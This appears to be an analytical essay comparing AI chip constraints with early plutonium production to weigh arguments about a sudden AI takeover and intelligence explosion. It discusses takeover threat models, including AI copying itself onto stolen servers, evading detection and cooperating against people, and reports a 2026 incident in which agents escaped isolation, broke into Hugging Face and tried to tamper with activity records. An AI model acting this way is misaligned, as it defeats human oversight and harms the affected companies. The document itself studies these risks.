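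Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need licences, and inspectors would check that chips were still where their owners said. Unlike uranium, chips could also detect their own location and shut down if smuggled abroad.

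These proposals address whether governments can control who gets an input, not whether the input limits a developer after its first success. Governments could keep chips from terrorists while the leading company had more than it could use, and a shortage could hold that company back even if no government controlled chips. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to a claim about limits on use, however, when they write that power will depend on how capable AI systems are and how many chips there are to run them.

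They also compare the effect of computing power on a model's capability with the effect of fissile material on a bomb's yield. The first bombs fit this comparison poorly. The Hiroshima bomb contained about ten times as much fissile material by weight as the Nagasaki bomb, but less of it split.

### Slow expansion and better designs

The comparison works well for the delay between a first success and large-scale use. A new American production reactor usually took about three years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that improvements in AI hardware also typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. A company cannot get ten times as many chips in a month, however good its model is.

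But chip capacity has been growing much faster than plutonium capacity did. Hanford's design capacity roughly quadrupled between the end of 1950 and April 1955, while the world's AI computing power about tripled in 2025 alone. A company short of chips will probably wait less time for them than the Atomic Energy Commission waited for plutonium.

Better design makes the existing supply go further in both cases. Composite cores let the United States build more bombs from plutonium that Hanford had already separated, and better software gets more out of chips already running. The gains in AI have been much larger. By mid-1950 the United States had about twice as many bombs as its plutonium would have allowed with Nagasaki-type cores, partly because it was also using uranium. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a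 year since 2023, although some of that came from cheaper chips.

A shortage of something other than the main input can also limit output. In 1947 American plutonium sat unused for lack of explosive castings and initiators. For AI the missing input could be useful work. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an article arguing that the chips now being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asking whether there would be work for them. If there isn't, more chips will add little, as more plutonium would have in 1947.

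### Chips are more like plants than plutonium

Sastry and colleagues point out that their analogy is inexact, because a chip is where processing happens, not the material being processed. They compare a chip to a centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

A plant running at a constant rate keeps adding to the stockpile. At 20 kg of plutonium a month, Hanford could have supplied about 39 Nagasaki-type cores after one year and 116 after three. A fixed set of chips that can run 100,000 copies of a model today can still run only 100,000 in three years, unless the software improves. Only the copies' work accumulates, so a shortage of chips limits how fast a company gets work done. This matters most when a rival might finish first.

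Chips can also be reused, whereas a bomb's plutonium is gone once the bomb explodes. A chip's owner can move it from serving customers to research, or rent it to someone else, as xAI did to Anthropic. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission could not rent extra plutonium production capacity, because no one else had a plant like Hanford.

The most important difference is how much capacity is available at the moment of success. Two weeks before the July 1945 test, Hanford had separated only enough plutonium for two cores, and the test used one of them. A developer that has just trained a model already has the cluster that trained it. By the estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, that cluster could run tens of thousands of copies of the model on short texts without any new chips, though the developer might prefer to use it to train the next model.

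A bomb design, like model weights, is information that can be copied easily. Soviet spies copied one, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. Stolen weights would save a thief far more work than a stolen bomb design. Sastry and colleagues note that access to design information has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb, while published weights would let someone with moderate expertise skip the huge amount of computing needed for training. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but 11 H100s have enough memory for one copy of Llama 3.1 405B.

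An AI developer can be short of chips, as several were in 2026, and still be in a very different position from a country that has just tested its first bomb. The developer is short relative to enormous demand, whereas the United States could not have dropped ten bombs in August 1945 at any price.

### Whether the first system would bring its own workforce

This difference matters most in the dispute about sudden takeover. Some people fear that the first AI to match human experts could quickly give its developer, or the AI itself, an advantage too large for anyone else to resist. If deploying copies of that AI were as slow as building early bombs, everyone else would have time to respond.

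The case for delay is that a developer can run only as many copies as its chips allow, must also serve customers, and has to wait for new chips. The first system to do a difficult job may need far more computation than later ones. Progress might also be gradual enough for rivals to keep up. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes an influential estimate of four years between AI that can do 20 percent of human tasks and AI that can do all of them. The magazine presents this as a fast transition, but the American monopoly on the bomb also lasted four years.

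Holden Karnofsky made the opposite case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asked whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried, even if each was only about as capable as a person. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

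The computing power used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies of the model for a year each. Karnofsky estimated that such a workforce would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He expected it to grow because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to use hardware more efficiently.

Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies is large because he assumed a very large training run, not because he assumed that each copy needs unusually little compute. Running Llama 3.1 405B at 50 tokens a second takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, a little less than half his figure for a human-level system. But training it on 15 trillion tokens takes only about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly one 27,000th of what he assumed. If the first human-level system took 10²⁷ operations to train, the same calculation would give about 300,000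 copies running for a year. His training figure was also about ten times what would be available in 2036 according to the forecast he relied on.

If training a system took little hardware, plenty of the world's chips might be left to run copies of it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that by the time someone develops the software for human-level AI, there may already be enough computers to run a great many copies at high speed.

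But those chips would allow a sudden expansion only if somebody could get hold of them quickly. The developer would not own them, so it would have to rent them, or the AI would have to break into them. Rental prices rose in spring 2026, which suggests that few of the chips were idle. Copies whose work was valuable enough could outbid the existing users, but a very large order would push up prices and attract attention.

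Chan and colleagues base their estimate on hardware that already exists. Following Epoch AI's method, they start from 10¹³ tokens, roughly what OpenAI's inference chips could generate in a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day:

10¹³ ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

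The estimate is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. At 50 tokens a second per copy, 10¹³ tokens a day would be enough to run about 2.3 million copies at once. This is fewer than 20 million because each copy counts as almost nine researchers: it works around the clock and generates tokens about three times as fast as the calculation requires.

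The weak point in this estimate is the figure of 500,000 tokens, which comes from models that could not do the full job of an expert researcher. A model that could do the full job might need many more tokens. If it needed 100 times as many, OpenAI's chips could still support the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, far more than the thousands that leading AI companies employ. So the estimate could be off by a large factor and the first such system would still provide a large workforce as soon as it was built.

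In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He expects the copies to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. But running the copies faster means fewer of them fit on the same chips. If a person thinks at ten words a second, as AI 2027 assumes, even ten times human speed is about 130 tokens a second, at least twice as fast as the leading commercial models ran in 2026. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software the copies use, may not respond quickly enough for them to work at full speed.

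### Whether a larger workforce would speed up AI research

Millions of AI workers would not be a decisive advantage if they had few resources. The argument for a sudden takeover usually includes the claim that these workers would improve AI itself. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who would then find even better algorithms. If this loop were fast enough, slow chip production would matter much less.

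Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI workers. In their model, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* the computing power for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, human and AI:

rate of improvement in *A* = *θA*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>

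*F* combines computing power and labour into a single measure of research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* reflects whether ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Because better algorithms reduce the compute each AI researcher needs, *L* grows with *A* even when the number of chips stays the same.

If extra labour can readily replace experiments, progress in this model accelerates without limit whenever *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. If it cannot, *φ* alone must be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also have made progress accelerate without limit. In this second case, labour and experiments would be like plutonium and initiators, because doubling one does little good when the other has run out.

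One study looked at how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. It used these changes to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when labour cannot replace computing power at all and above 1 when it can do so readily. The estimate was 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion. But experiments on models close to the largest size get more expensive as models grow. When the study counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

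Both results are weak evidence because they depend on 27 yearly observations and some guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run each year, which is what the second estimate is about. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

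According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop could stall if a company had too little computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers, or for training the improved models. The company would have to divide its chips among these uses. Running the 2.3 million copies in the calculation above would leave none of OpenAI's inference chips for customers.

Chan and colleagues also consider whether research runs into diminishing returns. Their measure, *r*, is the ratio of how much progress rises with extra labour to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1. Studies of three fields of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, although in two fields the plausible range extended below 1. With average values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the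 first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

This calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. It also shows that an explosion of this kind need not be sudden compared with the growth of the chip supply. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. At that pace it would grow about sevenfold in 17 months, and rivals would be buying chips too. Training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow the explosion further unless the AI researchers found a way to improve existing models without retraining them.

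The researcher Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect diminishing returns to matter less than in the past. In a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, he described a period in which computing became a million times more productive while the number of human researchers needed to sustain the improvement rose 18-fold. If AI does the research, he argued, each doubling of computing performance also roughly doubles the supply of labour, so a millionfold gain would provide far more than 18 times as many researchers. But his example depends on better chips, which take time to manufacture even if AI designs them.

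How far software alone could go is even less certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, which would leave much room for improvement. On this estimate, a software feedback loop could multiply effective training compute by a million within a decade, on top of other growth. That averages about fourfold a year, although the gains might come in a short burst. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord warns that an explosion might stop well before it reached the limits of intelligence, because today's kinds of chip or neural network may have much lower limits. In that case, the leader's further progress would again depend on hardware.

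### How much of the world's computing power each argument assumes

The estimates are based on very different amounts of hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips. If Anthropic had no more chips than OpenAI, the world total was between about 9 million and 23 million H100 equivalents.

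The table compares the arguments with that total. The hardware figures for Hendrycks and colleagues and for Amodei are inferred from the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 405B on short texts, so larger models or longer inputs would need more hardware. The figure for Karnofsky assumes that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak performance.

| Argument | AI workforce | Hardware | Share of world total, end of 2025 |
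|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10,000 copies | 1,000 to 6,000 H100s | Under 0.1% |
| Amodei | Each million copies | 120,000 to 600,000 H100s | 0.5 to 7% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2 million to 200 million researcher equivalents | OpenAI's inference chips | Part of OpenAI's 7 to 20% |
| Karnofsky | About 300 million copies | 80 million H100s for a year | About 4 to 9 times the total |

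Karnofsky imagined a system arriving around 2036, so his calculation unsurprisingly needs more chips than existed in 2025. But we cannot use it to estimate how large a workforce a system trained on today's clusters would have. Bostrom's argument does not assume a fixed share of hardware, and it is strongest if the AI or its developer can acquire much of the hardware that other people own. The case for delay instead assumes that a developer would be limited to roughly the share it already has.

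The smallest estimate in the table poses the biggest problem for the case for delay. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human pace. They argue that even if the copies made research only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of progress into a year. A large developer could find the chips to run that many copies without giving up many customers. It is doubtful that research would go ten times faster, because the copies would also need chips for their experiments, but a shortage of inference compute would probably not be the main obstacle.

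A better reason to expect delay is that OpenAI and Anthropic have at most 20 percent of the chips between them. The other companies can use the rest to run their own AI systems in response, provided those systems are nearly as good. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if AI systems in different companies cooperated against people. That is possible, but it is an assumption about the systems' goals, which don't depend on the number of chips.

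### Whether a few copies could matter

A few bombs could destroy cities and perhaps deter a war, but could not defeat the Soviet Union. A few copies of an AI could also be enough for some tasks but not others. They could be enough for a task that needs to succeed only once, because people can reuse the resulting information any number of times, whereas each early bomb could destroy one city. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a dangerous new pathogen, since people could then share the design widely. A computer virus could likewise spread without any more help from the model that wrote it.

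Somebody would still have to make the pathogen in a laboratory. Other aims, such as replacing a country's workforce or running a large research programme, require many copies of a model working for a long time. A shortage of chips would limit these aims much more than the search for a single software flaw.

Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation, communicated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Breaking into one company is far from a decisive advantage over a government, but it took very little hardware. By the Llama estimates, 1,200 copies would need between about 140 and 700 H100s. Even if these agents needed ten times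 as many, they would have used less than half a percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Karnofsky also considered what would happen if people deliberately ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's hardware. He thought a single system might still break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit human allies and earn money to rent more. He quotes Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The danger in this scenario depends on how easily the first few copies could multiply, whereas bombs cannot produce the plutonium needed to make more bombs.

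The hardest part for such a system would probably be growing unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues write that a single copy is extremely difficult to detect because it runs on so little hardware, but large-scale use needs thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. An AI spread thinly over many stolen servers might escape notice for longer, but the slow links between them would make it harder to run a large model.

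A few copies of an AI system could also matter because other governments might react to them. The Soviet test of 1949 changed American policy although the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only a few bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage a rival's most threatening AI projects before they are finished, by hacking them or, at worst, by attacking data centres. Data centres above ground are hard to defend, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. A country that announced a breakthrough while it could run only a few copies might therefore alarm its rivals well before it had gained much from the system.
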